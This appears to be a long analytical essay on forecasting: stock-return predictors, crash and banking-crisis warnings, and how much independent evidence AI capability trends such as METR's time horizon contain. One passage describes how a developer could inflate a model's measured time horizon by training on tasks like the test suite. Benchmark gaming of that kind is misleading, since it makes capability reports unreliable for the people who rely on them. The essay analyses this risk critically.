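Welch and Goyal plotted each predictor's cumulative lead over the historical average, which shows when it forecast better or worse than that average. Many of the gains came in the oil crisis of 1973 to 1975, when the S&P 500 fell from 108 in October 1973 to 64 in September 1974, then rose to 95 by June 1975. The dividend-price ratio did best from 1937 to 1984, but more than half of its out-of-sample gain in those 48 years came from the oil crisis. About half of the gain from business investment did too. Stock as a share of new financing was the only variable in the table with a positive out-of-sample score, and that was also due to the oil crisis years.

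It isn't obvious how to treat these three years. An investor who had foreseen the crash would have benefited greatly, and nobody could have known beforehand which years to leave out. Welch and Goyal therefore warn against reading too much or too little into the episode. But the years were consecutive and had a common cause, so they are closer to one successful prediction than to three. Over the next thirty years, no predictor of yearly returns that an investor could have used beat the historical average.

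The results for five-year returns were a little better. Business investment relative to capital had an out-of-sample R² of 13% over the full period and 28% over the last thirty years. At the end of 1997 it implied an equity premium of about −1% over the next five years, while the historical average implied 31%. The actual premium was −23%. Welch and Goyal called the variable promising but declined to endorse it because the sample contained so few separate five-year periods.

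### Newer predictors

In *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) examined 29 variables from 26 papers published after Goyal and Welch's first study, along with the original 17, using data up to the end of 2021. More than a third of the new variables were no longer significant in-sample, and half of the others forecast poorly out-of-sample, so at most nine or ten of the 29 passed both tests. The paper describes only a small number of all the variables, old and new, as still performing reasonably well.

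This test was lenient because the samples included the years of data in which researchers had first discovered the variables. A predictor could lose its significance only if it performed badly enough in later years to outweigh its good results in the earlier ones.

*A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, an earlier version by Welch, Goyal and Zafirov with data to 2020, has results for each variable. Business investment relative to capital, which had failed the yearly test in 2007, was among the survivors. In quarterly data it now had an in-sample R² of 3.9% and an out-of-sample R² of 2.3%. In yearly data, accruals (reported profits that companies have not received in cash) had an out-of-sample R² of 12% to 17%, and growth in consumer spending had one of 5% to 7%.

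Stock as a share of new financing, which Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler proposed as a predictor in 2000, was the only success in the table above. But by 2020 its out-of-sample score was negative in both versions that Welch and colleagues tried. Lettau and Ludvigson's measure did worse, with an out-of-sample R² of −11.6%. Its slope was 2.64 in the first half of the sample and −0.54 in the second.

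### Putting limits on the forecasts

Campbell and Thompson accepted that simple regressions had forecast badly, but thought that no sensible investor would have followed them blindly. For example, share prices in the early 1930s were very low relative to earnings. In theory, this should lead to high returns, but the slope estimated from the data up to then happened to be negative, so the regression forecast lower returns from shares than from Treasury bills. Campbell and Thompson proposed that investors ignore a predictor when its slope has the wrong sign, and replace any negative forecast of the equity premium with zero.

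These rules raised the out-of-sample R² of the dividend-price ratio for monthly returns from −0.65% to 0.08%, and that of the consumption measure from −1.36% to 0.27%. Three of the four variables that passed Kostakis and colleagues' in-sample test at short horizons had a positive out-of-sample R² even without these rules: the Treasury bill rate (0.52%), the gap between long- and short-term interest rates (0.46%) and the earnings-price ratio (0.12%).

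A stricter approach is to take the slope from theory instead of estimating it. If dividends grow at a steady rate and the yield stays constant, the return on shares equals the dividend yield plus the growth rate. With growth of 2%, a yield of 3% implies a return of 5% and a yield of 4% implies a return of 6%, so the slope is one. Campbell and Thompson tried eleven forecasts with this fixed slope, based on different valuation ratios, some with adjustments for growth and interest rates. All eleven had positive scores in monthly data, from 0.24% to 0.97%, while the scores with estimated slopes ranged from −0.66% to 0.32%. The theory is only roughly true, but its slope did better than one estimated from a short and noisy record.

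Welch and Goyal were not persuaded. They found that the second rule replaced the dividend yield's forecast with zero in 54% of months. For another predictor, based on the relative prices of riskier and safer shares, the whole advantage came from applying the rule in 66 months between 1957 and 1963. Even with the rules in place, seven of the eleven predictors that were significant in-sample had negative out-of-sample scores. It is also hard to know whether an investor in 1930 would have adopted these rules, since Campbell and Thompson proposed them after the failures were known.

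Both papers find that the dividend-price ratio stopped predicting yearly returns, although their overall scores differ. Welch and Goyal report an out-of-sample R² of −2.1%, while Campbell and Thompson report 5.5% before applying any rules. Campbell and Thompson's R² is about 10% for 1927 to 1956, 9% for 1956 to 1980, and −16% for 1980 to 2005. The last figure is close to Welch and Goyal's −15% for the final thirty years. The overall scores differ largely because the papers give different weight to the years before the predictor stopped working. Campbell and Thompson start scoring forecasts in 1927, decades later than Welch and Goyal, and they also measure returns differently.

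### Why a tiny R² can be valuable

Campbell and Thompson show that even an out-of-sample R² of 0.43% a month has value, by comparing it with how much an investor earns without any predictor. The standard measure of those earnings is the Sharpe ratio, *S*, the average equity premium divided by its standard deviation. For US shares since 1871, *S* is 0.108 a month, so *S*² is about 1.2%.

Suppose an investor puts more money into shares when the expected premium is higher and less when the risk is higher. Let *A* stand for the investor's dislike of risk. The average excess return on the portfolio is

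*S²/A* without the predictor, and *(S² + R²) / (A(1 − R²))* with it.

When both *S*² and *R*² are small, the predictor raises the average excess return by a proportion of about *R*²/*S*², which here is 0.43/1.2, or 36%. For an investor with a moderate dislike of risk (*A* = 3), that is about 1.7 percentage points a year, though part of this is payment for taking more risk. A predictor with a monthly *R*² of 10% would be suspect, because it would multiply the investor's excess return about tenfold, and other people would have found such an opportunity.

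Slightly better forecasts help investors because they can act on them every month for decades, and the small gains add up. A developer preparing for a particular dangerous capability has only one date to forecast, when that capability crosses the danger threshold, so a predictor that improves the forecast by half a percent is of no practical use for that purpose.

### How a genuine predictor can fail the test

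A bad out-of-sample score does not prove that returns are unpredictable. Cochrane (2007), in *The Dog That Did Not Bark*, simulated histories in which returns were predictable and all the movement in the dividend yield came from changes in expected returns. He ran the real-time test on each history, starting in year 20. The dividend yield beat the historical average in only about 20% of them, and in 30% to 40% it did worse than it had in the real data. The yield changes so slowly that a few decades of data are not enough to estimate the slope precisely, and an investor who relies on a bad estimate can easily do worse than one who ignores the yield.

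Cochrane had a separate reason to believe in predictability. When the dividend yield is unusually high, it tends to return to normal, and this can happen only if prices rise or dividends fall relative to their usual growth. A high yield must therefore predict high returns, low dividend growth, or some of both. In yearly data the slopes of the two regressions are tied together by

*slope for returns ≈ 1 − 0.964ρ + slope for dividend growth*

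where ρ is the persistence of the yield. Cochrane's estimate of ρ was 0.941, which makes the first part of the right-hand side 0.093. If returns were unpredictable, the slope for dividend growth would have to be about −0.093. The actual estimate was 0.008, so dividends showed no sign of doing their share. This missing evidence is the dog of the title, which comes from a Sherlock Holmes story in which a dog's silence is the clue.

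In simulations with unpredictable returns, a test based on this idea gave a result as extreme as the real one only 1.8% of the time. The share rose to 7.3% when Cochrane set ρ at 0.99, so the evidence is strong but depends on how persistent the yield really is. Erik Hjalmarsson and Tamás Kiss later argued that dividend growth adds nothing to other good tests, and Cochrane (2021) replied in *The Dog and the Straw Man*.

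Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, argued more generally that a predictor that works in-sample but fails out-of-sample need not be a fluke, as many economists had assumed. They set both kinds of test to give false alarms at the same rate and found that, when researchers had considered only one predictor, the in-sample test was better at detecting a real effect in every case they tried. An out-of-sample test misses more real effects because it scores only the later part of the data, and its first forecasts use slopes estimated from very little data. This alone could explain why so many predictors pass in-sample tests and fail out-of-sample ones.

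This result is limited because it relies on large-sample theory and assumes that each series tends to return to an average. The dividend yield barely does so, and for such series ordinary in-sample tests give too many false positives because of the small-sample bias that Stambaugh described. Inoue and Kilian also count it as an advantage that an in-sample test can detect a relationship that held for only part of the period. That is reasonable if the question is whether the relationship ever existed, but someone making a forecast now would want to know whether it had ended.

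Critics argued that out-of-sample tests have low power. Welch and Goyal replied that critics should consider only predictors that had already passed the in-sample test, since nobody would use the others. In simulations based on the book-to-market ratio, where the effect was real and stable, the out-of-sample test detected it 42% of the time overall but 67% of the time when the in-sample result was significant.

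Their second answer was that the forecasts failed at the wrong time for badly estimated slopes to be the cause. Bad estimates should make forecasts poor at first and better as data accumulate, as in the five-year example, but the actual predictors did well early and badly late. Even the line fitted with hindsight to the whole sample predicted worse than the average in the last thirty years, with an R² of −4.8% for the dividend-price ratio and −12.4% for the book-to-market ratio. Early estimation error can't explain that, so either the relationship changed, perhaps because of a lasting shift in average valuation ratios, or the predictors had a long run of bad luck.

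The predictors may have failed through bad luck. In a 2005 draft, Campbell and Thompson showed that even a genuine predictor with a constant slope is quite likely to forecast poorly for an extended period. Some of the failures were also linked, because dividend-price, earnings-price and book-to-market ratios all have the share price in the denominator. The boom of the late 1990s therefore made all of them look wrong at once. However, Welch and Goyal found that many of the other variables had been forecasting poorly long before then. At least some of the relationships probably weakened, although these tests can't show which ones.

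Cochrane thought both sides were right, because they were answering different questions. An in-sample test uses all the data to check whether two things were related over a period. It can't show whether anyone could have used the relationship, or whether it still holds. An out-of-sample test measures how well a particular forecasting method would have worked over a particular period. A bad score may mean that there was no relationship, that there was one but the forecaster couldn't estimate it well enough, or that it changed.

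### Averaging many forecasts

Because individual predictors were unreliable, *Out-of-Sample Equity Premium Prediction* (Rapach, Strauss and Zhou, 2010) recommended making a separate forecast from each one and combining the forecasts. The combination beat the historical average consistently over time and by a significant margin.

Averaging forecasts lets errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose one predictor implies a return of 12%, another implies 4%, and the actual return is 6%. The squared errors are 36 and 4, which average 20. The mean of the two forecasts is 8%, with a squared error of only 4. The mean forecast's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of the individual forecasts, and the gap grows as the forecasts disagree more. The mean forecast may still be less accurate than the historical average return, so the two have to be compared on data.

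Averaging also keeps the forecast closer to the historical average. With 15 predictors, one that departs from the historical average by three percentage points moves the combined forecast by only 0.2 points. A single regression on all the variables, which scored −139%, uses much the same information but doesn't limit each predictor's influence in this way. Welch and Goyal had tried blending each predictor's forecast with the historical average, using weights learned from past errors. These blends almost always did worse than the historical average alone. Estimating the weights brings back some of the error that simple averaging avoids.

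Faria and Verona (2024), in *Forecast combination in the frequency domain*, combine forecasts in a way that allows predictability to differ between slow and fast movements in the data. They report markedly more accurate forecasts than the standard method gives. But a successful combination doesn't show which of its predictors are useful, so it is little help in deciding whether to trust a particular indicator.

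### Choosing among many candidates

If a researcher tests 20 useless, independent predictors, each with a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This can happen without anyone searching dishonestly, for example if 20 researchers test one predictor each and journals publish only the results that look significant.

Out-of-sample tests don't protect against this, although many economists thought they did. Inoue and Kilian explain that because the data are historical, a researcher who runs a real-time test sees the result immediately and can then try another variable. If 20 useless predictors each have a 5% chance of passing an out-of-sample test, the chance that at least one will pass is again 64%. Requiring a predictor to pass both kinds of test helps less than one might expect, because the same lucky years can produce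 both results. Inoue and Rossi warn in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* that researchers can also get a good score by trying different lengths of data for the estimates.

One remedy is to require stronger evidence when more variables have been tried. Goyal and colleagues examined 46. If all 46 were useless and unrelated, two or three would still look significant at the 5% level. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm at 5% would require a t-statistic above about 3.3 rather than the usual 2. In the version with data to 2020, four variables meet that standard in at least one specification. Two of them, business investment and growth in consumer spending, also have positive out-of-sample scores. The other two have negative scores: a predictor that Kelly and Pruitt extracted from the valuations of many groups of shares, and a measure of whether consumer spending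 is above its trend. Accruals, with t-statistics of 2.7 and 3.0, fall just short despite having the best out-of-sample scores. Even 3.3 is too low if researchers tried other variables without publishing the results, and nobody knows how many they tried. An analyst who compares dozens of AI benchmarks with past incidents and reports the closest match should apply a similar correction.

The other remedy is to wait for data that did not exist when the researcher chose the predictor. Welch and Goyal admit that their own tests were not truly out-of-sample in this sense, and say they would want to see a model perform well in the years after its discovery before trusting it. This is the cleanest test, but it is slow. For a predictor published at the end of 2010, data to the end of 2021 provide eleven new yearly returns, or two separate five-year returns.

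## Can slow-moving indicators warn of market crashes and financial crises?

A developer who wants to know when a model will cross a dangerous threshold is trying to predict a single event, which is more like a market crash or a banking crisis than an average return. Crashes and crises are rare, start at a fairly definite time, and do less damage to people who have prepared. An indicator that has predicted average returns poorly might still show that a crash has become more likely.

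### The valuation warning of 1996

The best-known warning came in December 1996, when John Campbell and Robert Shiller told the governors of the Federal Reserve that US shares were very expensive by historical standards. They relied on the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (CAPE), which divides share prices by average profits over the previous ten years, adjusted for inflation. Averaging over ten years keeps one unusual year from distorting the ratio. In January 1997 CAPE was about 28, against a long-run average of about 16. In the past, high ratios had mostly come down through falling prices, and Campbell and Shiller's regressions implied that inflation-adjusted prices would fall substantially over the next ten years.

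Greenwood, Shleifer and You note in *Bubbles for Fama* (2018) that prices doubled before they fell. The S&P 500 stood at about 750 at the time of the warning, peaked at 1,527 in March 2000 and bottomed out in October 2002 at 777, still slightly above where it had been at the warning. The table shows roughly what $100 invested at the end of 1996 would have become, with dividends reinvested and before taxes and costs.

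| End of year | Shares | Treasury bills |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $210 | $115 |
| 2002 | $130 | $130 |
| 2006 | $225 | $140 |

An investor who moved from shares to Treasury bills at the end of 1996 was far behind the stock market three years later and only caught up by the end of 2002, after shares had lost more than a third of their value. To gain from selling, the investor had to buy back within a few months of the low or wait until early 2009, when the next crash brought prices down again. Ten years after the warning, share prices were about 50% higher after inflation, although Campbell and Shiller's regressions had implied a fall. They were right that the market was vulnerable, since it eventually lost almost half its value, but it fell from twice the level that had worried them.

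One episode is too little evidence to show whether valuation is a good guide to timing. Cliff Asness, Antti Ilmanen and Thomas Maloney (2017) used more than a century of data to test a strategy of holding more shares when CAPE was low and fewer when it was high. The strategy earned little more than holding shares throughout, and it did worse in the more recent half of the data. One reason was that CAPE drifted upwards, so the strategy held too few shares during long periods of rising prices.

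That drift also makes it hard to say what counts as expensive. In autumn 2017 CAPE passed 32, nearly double its long-run average of 16.6. Advisor Perspectives' *CAPE Fear* (2018) argued that shares were expensive whether the normal level was 16, 20 or somewhat higher, and that returns would be low. By the end of 2024 share prices had more than doubled.

### What happens after prices double

Eugene Fama, who won a Nobel prize for his work on asset prices, doubts that anyone can identify a bubble in advance. He defines one as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and argues that returns after big price rises are not unusually low. Greenwood and colleagues tested this on 48 US industries. They looked for every case between 1928 and 2012 in which an industry's shares returned at least 100% in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points.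 The shares also had to be up by at least 50% over five years, which ruled out recoveries from a slump. An industry that qualified couldn't qualify again for two years. These criteria produced 40 run-ups.

They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% from any point in the next two years. They chose a short window so that no one could call a bubble in 1996 and claim success when the crash came in 2000.

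Fama was right about average returns. Over the two years after a run-up, the average return was 0%, the same as the market's. But 21 of the 40 industries (53%) crashed, compared with a 14% chance of a crash for an industry in any two-year period. Those 21 lost 42% on average and the other 19 gained 46%, so the losses and gains almost exactly cancelled out in the overall average.

The risk rises with the size of the run-up. In the table, a boom is a return over the next two years that is at least 40 percentage points above the return on Treasury bills.

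| Size of run-up | Cases | Crashed | Boomed | Average two-year return relative to market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 20% | 3% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 14% | 1% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 18% | 0% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 10% | −14% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 13% | −10% |

After the largest run-ups a crash was close to certain, but its timing was uncertain. In the 21 crashes that followed a 100% run-up, prices on average rose another 30% and peaked six months after the industry qualified. In four cases, including coal in June 2008, prices peaked in the month the industry qualified. Computer hardware and software both qualified in March 1999, after which hardware rose 113% over 17 months and software rose 59% over 11 months. An investor who sold software shares in March 1999 avoided a 36% loss over the next two years, but one who bet on a fall by selling borrowed shares would have faced a 54%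 rise in the first year.

Some run-ups were not followed by a crash within two years. Healthcare shares qualified as a run-up in April 1978 and gained 70% over the next two years. They then qualified again and gained another 124%.

Forty cases is a small sample, and the cases are not independent. Four were part of the technology boom of the late 1990s, and another four came in 1928 and 1929. Greenwood and colleagues accounted for this dependence in their standard errors and repeated the analysis on 107 run-ups in 31 other countries. Half of those ended in a crash, close to the US figure. But crashes were more common abroad to begin with, at 24%, so a run-up roughly doubled the risk there and almost quadrupled it in the United States.

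They also found that run-ups were more likely to end badly if volatility was increasing, companies were issuing a lot of new shares, prices were accelerating, or newer companies were rising faster than older ones. Several of these signs held up after a correction for the number of variables tried. The signs improved forecasts of returns but still didn't identify the peak.

### Signals, false alarms and missed crises

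Economists have built formal warning systems for currency crises, in which a country's exchange rate collapses or its central bank loses a large part of its foreign reserves defending the currency. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed watching monthly indicators such as exports and the exchange rate's deviation from trend. When an indicator passes a cutoff, it counts as a signal that a crisis may come within 24 months.

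The cutoff is a percentile of each country's own history. If it is the 80th percentile for growth in bank lending, a signal occurs whenever lending growth is among the highest 20% of readings for that country. To choose the percentile, the researcher sorts past months into four groups:

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A (correct warning) | B (false alarm) |
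| No signal | C (missed crisis) | D (correct silence) |

The noise-to-signal ratio compares how often signals occur in quiet times with how often they occur before crises:

*noise-to-signal ratio = [B / (B + D)] / [A / (A + C)]*

The researcher picks the cutoff that makes this ratio smallest. A ratio of 1 means that signals are equally common in both periods, so they are useless. Dividing the odds of a crisis by the ratio gives the odds after a signal. If 20% of months come before a crisis, the odds are one to four, and a signal with a ratio of 0.25 raises them to one to one, or a 50% chance. The ratio can favor indicators that rarely signal. An indicator that passed its cutoff once in 25 years, and happened to do so before a crisis, would have a perfect ratio of zero however many other crises it missed.

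Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, asked how useful such systems would have been just before the Asian crisis of 1997, when the currencies of Thailand, Indonesia, South Korea and Malaysia collapsed. They first re-estimated the indicators on data up to April 1995. The best indicator was an exchange rate far above its trend, with a ratio of 0.25. Only eight of the original 15 indicators had a ratio below 1, whereas Kaminsky and her co-authors had found 12.

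Berg and Pattillo then combined the indicators into a single probability of crisis, giving more weight to those with lower ratios, and applied it to 23 countries from May 1995 to December 1996. They counted an alarm whenever the probability exceeded 25%. These were the results, in country-months:

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 31 | 52 |
| No alarm | 91 | 286 |

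Of the 83 alarms, 63% were false, and the system missed 75% of the months that came before a crisis. A crisis followed 37% of alarms and 24% of months without an alarm. The noise-to-signal ratio was 0.61, much worse than that of the best single indicator on the earlier data. Raising the cutoff to 50% reduced the number of alarms to six, five of them correct, but the system then missed 117 of the 122 pre-crisis months.

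The system did somewhat better at ranking countries by how badly the crisis would hit them, accounting for 28% of the variation in the actual ranking. But it ranked the Philippines and Brazil as most at risk, and placed Thailand and Indonesia, which had two of the three worst crises, 16th and 18th out of 23. The paper's answer to the question in its title is "yes, but not very well".

Even that may be generous, because the test of whether the alarms beat guesswork (p = 0.014) treated the 460 country-months as independent. For two neighbouring months in the same country, the 24-month windows in which a crisis could occur overlap by 23 months, which is the same problem as with overlapping five-year returns. No country contributed more than 20 months, so the 122 pre-crisis months may have come from as few as seven countries.

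Two competing models did no better than guessing. One, by Jeffrey Sachs, Aaron Tornell and Andrés Velasco, had fitted the crises of 1995 well, with an R² of 69% across 20 countries, but the best version of it Berg and Pattillo tried accounted for 5% of the variation in the 1997 ranking. Many economists thought that weak bank supervision and investor panic had caused the Asian crisis, and the models contained little information about either. Governments and creditors may also respond to an alarm and avert the crisis, in which case a useful warning would be counted as a false alarm.

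Berg and Pattillo also reported, from related work, that the data did not generally support sharp cutoffs. A model in which risk rises gradually with the indicators usually forecast better than one in which risk jumps when an indicator passes a particular value.

### Credit booms and banking crises

More recent work on banking crises has had better results. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) used data on 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. It defined a crisis as either widespread bank failures together with a fall of more than 30% in bank shares, or a panic in which depositors and other short-term lenders withdrew their money.

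Credit growth alone was a weak predictor. The study therefore focused on times when credit and asset prices had both grown rapidly over the previous three years, which suggests that lenders have become unusually willing to lend. A country is in the business "red zone" if growth in business debt relative to GDP is in the top fifth of all readings and growth in share prices is in the top third. The cutoffs are a rise in debt of about 9% of GDP and a rise in share prices of about 30% after inflation. The household red zone uses household debt and house prices.

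A crisis began within three years in 45% of business red-zone cases and 37% of household red-zone cases. When neither credit nor asset prices were growing unusually fast, the rate was about 7%.

A looser rule catches more crises but gives more false alarms. For their "yellow zone", Greenwood and colleagues lowered the cutoffs to the top two-fifths for debt and the top two-thirds for prices.

| Warning rule | Country-years with a warning | Crisis within three years | Crises with a warning in the previous three years |
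|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow zone, business or household | 515 | 20% | 41 of 50 |
| Red zone, business or household | 170 | 36% | 32 of 50 |
| Red zone, business | 75 | 45% | 20 of 50 |
| Red zone, business and household | 19 | 79% | 7 of 44 |

No rule in the table gives reliable warnings and also catches every crisis. The most reliable rule missed 37 of the 44 crises for which there were data, and the rule that caught the most crises gave false warnings four times out of five.

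The researchers had chosen their cutoffs using data from the whole period, so they repeated the analysis using only the data available in each year. Being in the business red zone then raised the probability of a crisis within three years by 34 percentage points rather than 38, and being in the household red zone raised it by 24 rather than 30. Ending the data in 2000, to exclude the global crisis of 2008, hardly changed the business result and strengthened the household one. This evidence is much more robust than most of the evidence on stock returns, though the researchers still devised the zones after the crises had happened.

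### A window or a date

A 45% chance of a crisis within three years is a probability over a window, and it contains little information about the date. The cumulative figures for the business red zone are:

| Crisis begins within | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 13% |
| 2 years | 27% |
| 3 years | 45% |
| 4 years | 48% |

The chance that the crisis begins is therefore about 13% in the first year, 14% in the second, 18% in the third and 3% in the fourth. Even in the third year, when a crisis is most likely to begin, there is about an 82% chance that none does.

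The United States was in the household red zone every year from 2002 to 2006, and its crisis began in 2007. Under the three-year rule, the warnings in 2002 and 2003 were false alarms and those from 2004 to 2006 were correct, although all five came from the same credit boom. When information about credit booms in other countries is included, the estimated probability of a crisis rises from 31% in 2002 to 51% in 2006. Someone following these estimates would have seen the danger grow but had no particular reason to expect the crisis to begin in 2007.

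The signals approach has the same limitation, since an alarm counts as correct whether the crisis comes a month later or two years later. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises* cites a 2003 study by Hali Edison that found the approach useful for identifying vulnerable countries but unable to predict exactly when a crisis would happen.

Whether a window is narrow enough depends on how people plan to use it. An investor who sells too early gives up gains every month until the crash, so the date matters. A bank regulator can require banks to hold more capital, which costs something each year but protects them whenever the crisis comes. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion over three years and would avoid a known loss if a crisis occurred in that period. If the probability of a crisis is 45%, the precaution is worthwhile when the avoided loss exceeds about $2.2 billion;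 at 7%, the threshold rises to about $14 billion. Greenwood and colleagues concluded from a fuller version of this calculation that ignoring even acute warnings makes sense only if false alarms are extremely costly compared with missed crises.

An AI developer preparing safeguards is in a position more like the regulator's than the investor's, so the probability of crossing a dangerous threshold within a given period could be enough to act on. The 45% figure is the share of country-years in the business red zone that were followed by a crisis (34 of 75). Researchers could calculate it because banking crises have happened many times in many countries. The equivalent probability for AI is harder to estimate because there have been very few past crossings of dangerous thresholds.

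## How much independent evidence do AI capability trends contain?

AI analysts rely heavily on capability trends because there have been so few crossings of dangerous thresholds to learn from. METR collects about a thousand runs for each model it tests, and Ho and colleagues built their capability score from about 200 models and 40 benchmarks. But many of these data points largely repeat one another, so the number of separate observations is much smaller.

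### Four years of monthly readings

Suppose an index has a new value every month for four years, and an analyst wants to know how much it rises in a year. Twelve-month growth figures overlap, as five-year share returns do, so there are 37 readings but only four that don't overlap. If monthly changes are independent, neighbouring readings, which share 11 of their 12 months, have a correlation of 11/12, or about 0.92.

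Suppose the index rises by 10 points a year on average, and its monthly changes have a standard deviation of 1 point. Growth over twelve months then has a standard deviation of √12, or about 3.5 points. The average of four separate years has a standard error of 3.5/√4, or about 1.7. An analyst who treated the 37 overlapping twelve-month readings as independent would calculate a standard error of 3.5/√37, or about 0.57, and be far too confident. The actual standard error of their average is about 1.9, slightly larger than for the four separate years, because months near the beginning and end of the period count in fewer readings than months in the middle.

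Weekly or daily data wouldn't improve the estimate of average yearly growth, which is the last value minus the first, divided by four. The values in between don't affect it. They do show how noisy the index is (48 monthly changes are enough to estimate their standard deviation to within about 10%), but the growth rate could still be anywhere from 6.6 to 13.4 points a year.

This all assumes that a good or bad month shifts the index permanently. If AI progress instead followed a fixed line, and the scatter were only measurement error, every extra reading would help to locate the line. Published trend lines are usually fitted on this more favourable assumption. It's hard to say which assumption is closer to the truth, since the index reflects both research breakthroughs, which have lasting effects, and lucky test results, which don't.

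### How many models are behind the trends

METR's trend is based on fewer models than readers might infer from its charts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the original task suite produced estimates for 33 models, 17 of which were state of the art when released. METR re-estimated only 14 models on the enlarged suite, including 11 that had been state of the art, and reused the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to extend the trend back to 2019. Epoch AI covers many more models, but it estimates yearly improvement only from those that advanced the state of the art, so that estimate is based on far fewer than 200 models.

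There are more test results, but they also overlap. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, and models tend to do similarly well on tasks in the same family. Repeated runs add even less independent evidence. If runs were independent, a model's attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases, but this happened in 83%. A model that has failed a task once will usually fail it again, so the next five attempts provide little new information.

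Testing on more tasks makes the measurement of each model more precise, but it doesn't lengthen the historical record. METR calculates its confidence intervals by resampling task families, tasks and runs while keeping the list of models fixed. Its interval for the doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days, therefore reflects how much the estimate might change with other tasks, but not how much it might change if a few research decisions had gone differently and produced other models.

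METR's two task suites make it hard to judge how much changing the tasks affects the trend, because 155 of the 228 tasks in the new suite came from the old one. Both suites gave a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days with the old suite to 131 with the new one, mainly because GPT-4's estimates went down and GPT-5's went up. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, so part of the change is in what the suite measures.

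### Why a new model is only partly new evidence

Developers often build several releases on the same pretrained model, and those releases share many of its strengths and weaknesses, so counting each one as an independent reading gives that model too much weight. METR's chart includes two versions of GPT-4, from March and November 2023. Their time horizons were 5.4 and 8.5 minutes on the old tasks, which looked like progress, but 3.5 and 3.6 minutes on the new tasks.

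As a rough illustration, suppose twelve models come from four base models, three from each, and departures from the trend correlate at 0.7 between models with the same base. For estimating the average departure, the twelve provide as much evidence as 12/(1 + 2 × 0.7) = 5 independent models.

Capability charts also tend to emphasise models that set a record, and a series of records can't fall. If 20 models with exactly the same ability were tested one after another with a measurement error of 2 points, on average three or four would set a record (counting the first), and the final record would be 3.7 points above their true ability. A chart of only the records would show steady progress where there was none. This effect is too small to explain the actual trend, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which came out little more than a year apart, differ by 20 points on the ECI. But it makes the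 latest record more likely to be too high than too low, and it would make an actual decline look like a pause.

Errors in the tasks affect every model. METR uses the same human completion times for every model, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested what would happen if those times were wrong. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, but every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

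The doubling time is stable because multiplying every task's length by the same number shifts the trend line without changing its slope. An error that grew with task length would change the slope, which could happen if METR had hired stronger programmers to time the harder tasks. This is the one bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test for without more data, and testing more models would not reveal it either.

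Training aimed at the tests is another source of error that models may share. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results for tasks of two to four hours came from only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and that METR's published documentation describes the tasks. A developer could therefore raise its model's time horizon by training on similar contests, though this doesn't show that any developer has done so. The problem can also arise without cheating, because developers have put much of their effort into coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and most capability tests use the same kinds of task for the same reason.

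### Do the ECI and the time horizon confirm each other?

The ECI and the time horizon, which different organisations built, both suggest that progress sped up in 2024. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that both results may reflect the same measurement artefact, in which case their agreement would not be independent confirmation of the speed-up.

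The argument depends on how scores respond to improvement. If a model's chance of getting a single step right rises from 90% to 95%, its score on one-step tasks rises by five percentage points. On tasks that require ten correct steps, the same improvement raises its score from 35% (0.9¹⁰) to 60% (0.95¹⁰), a gain five times as large. METR's shortest tasks are single actions and its longer ones are more like chains of actions, so steady progress could seem to accelerate as models moved from the shortest tasks to the longer ones.

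Lewis thinks something similar happened to the ECI. Many of the benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are strengths of the reasoning models that arrived around the same time. The slopes of these newer benchmarks are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks, so they separate models of similar ability more sharply. Both measures could therefore have stretched at about the same point.

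The ECI formula has some protection against this. Because each benchmark has its own slope, the calculation can attribute large gaps in scores to a steep benchmark without changing the capability estimates. This requires every benchmark to follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness. The data provide little evidence about which shape is right. Lewis notes that when Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at both ends, the fit was practically the same (an R² of 0.868 against 0.864).

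Lewis calls the evidence for an artefact "far from conclusive". The benchmarks may really have become steeper, and the formula may have corrected for this properly. Older benchmarks may also look shallow only because most models tested on them were already close to the maximum score. Refitting the index to subsets of benchmarks might settle the matter, but Lewis didn't try it because, with so little data left, even a real acceleration could disappear.

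Some evidence also suggests that METR's results are not greatly distorted. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, reported a growth rate for 2023 to 2025 that excluded the very short tasks and was within 11% of the main rate for 2019 to 2025. Joining short tasks to long ones is therefore unlikely to have greatly changed the long-run trend, although this comparison is a weaker test of what happened in 2024.

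In the comments on Lewis's post, one reader defended the agreement between the two measures by comparing it to intelligence testing. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests that the tests have something in common, and the same seems to hold for AI models. Lewis accepted this as partial validation. It supports the claim that one model is better than another, but doesn't show how much better, which is needed to estimate growth.

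Nguyen and Fithian's work makes the agreement even less surprising. They estimated each model's general ability at METR's tasks without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these ability scores almost exactly matched METR's published time horizons, more closely than their own improved time-horizon estimates did. METR's chart may therefore be largely a general score for test performance, like the ECI.

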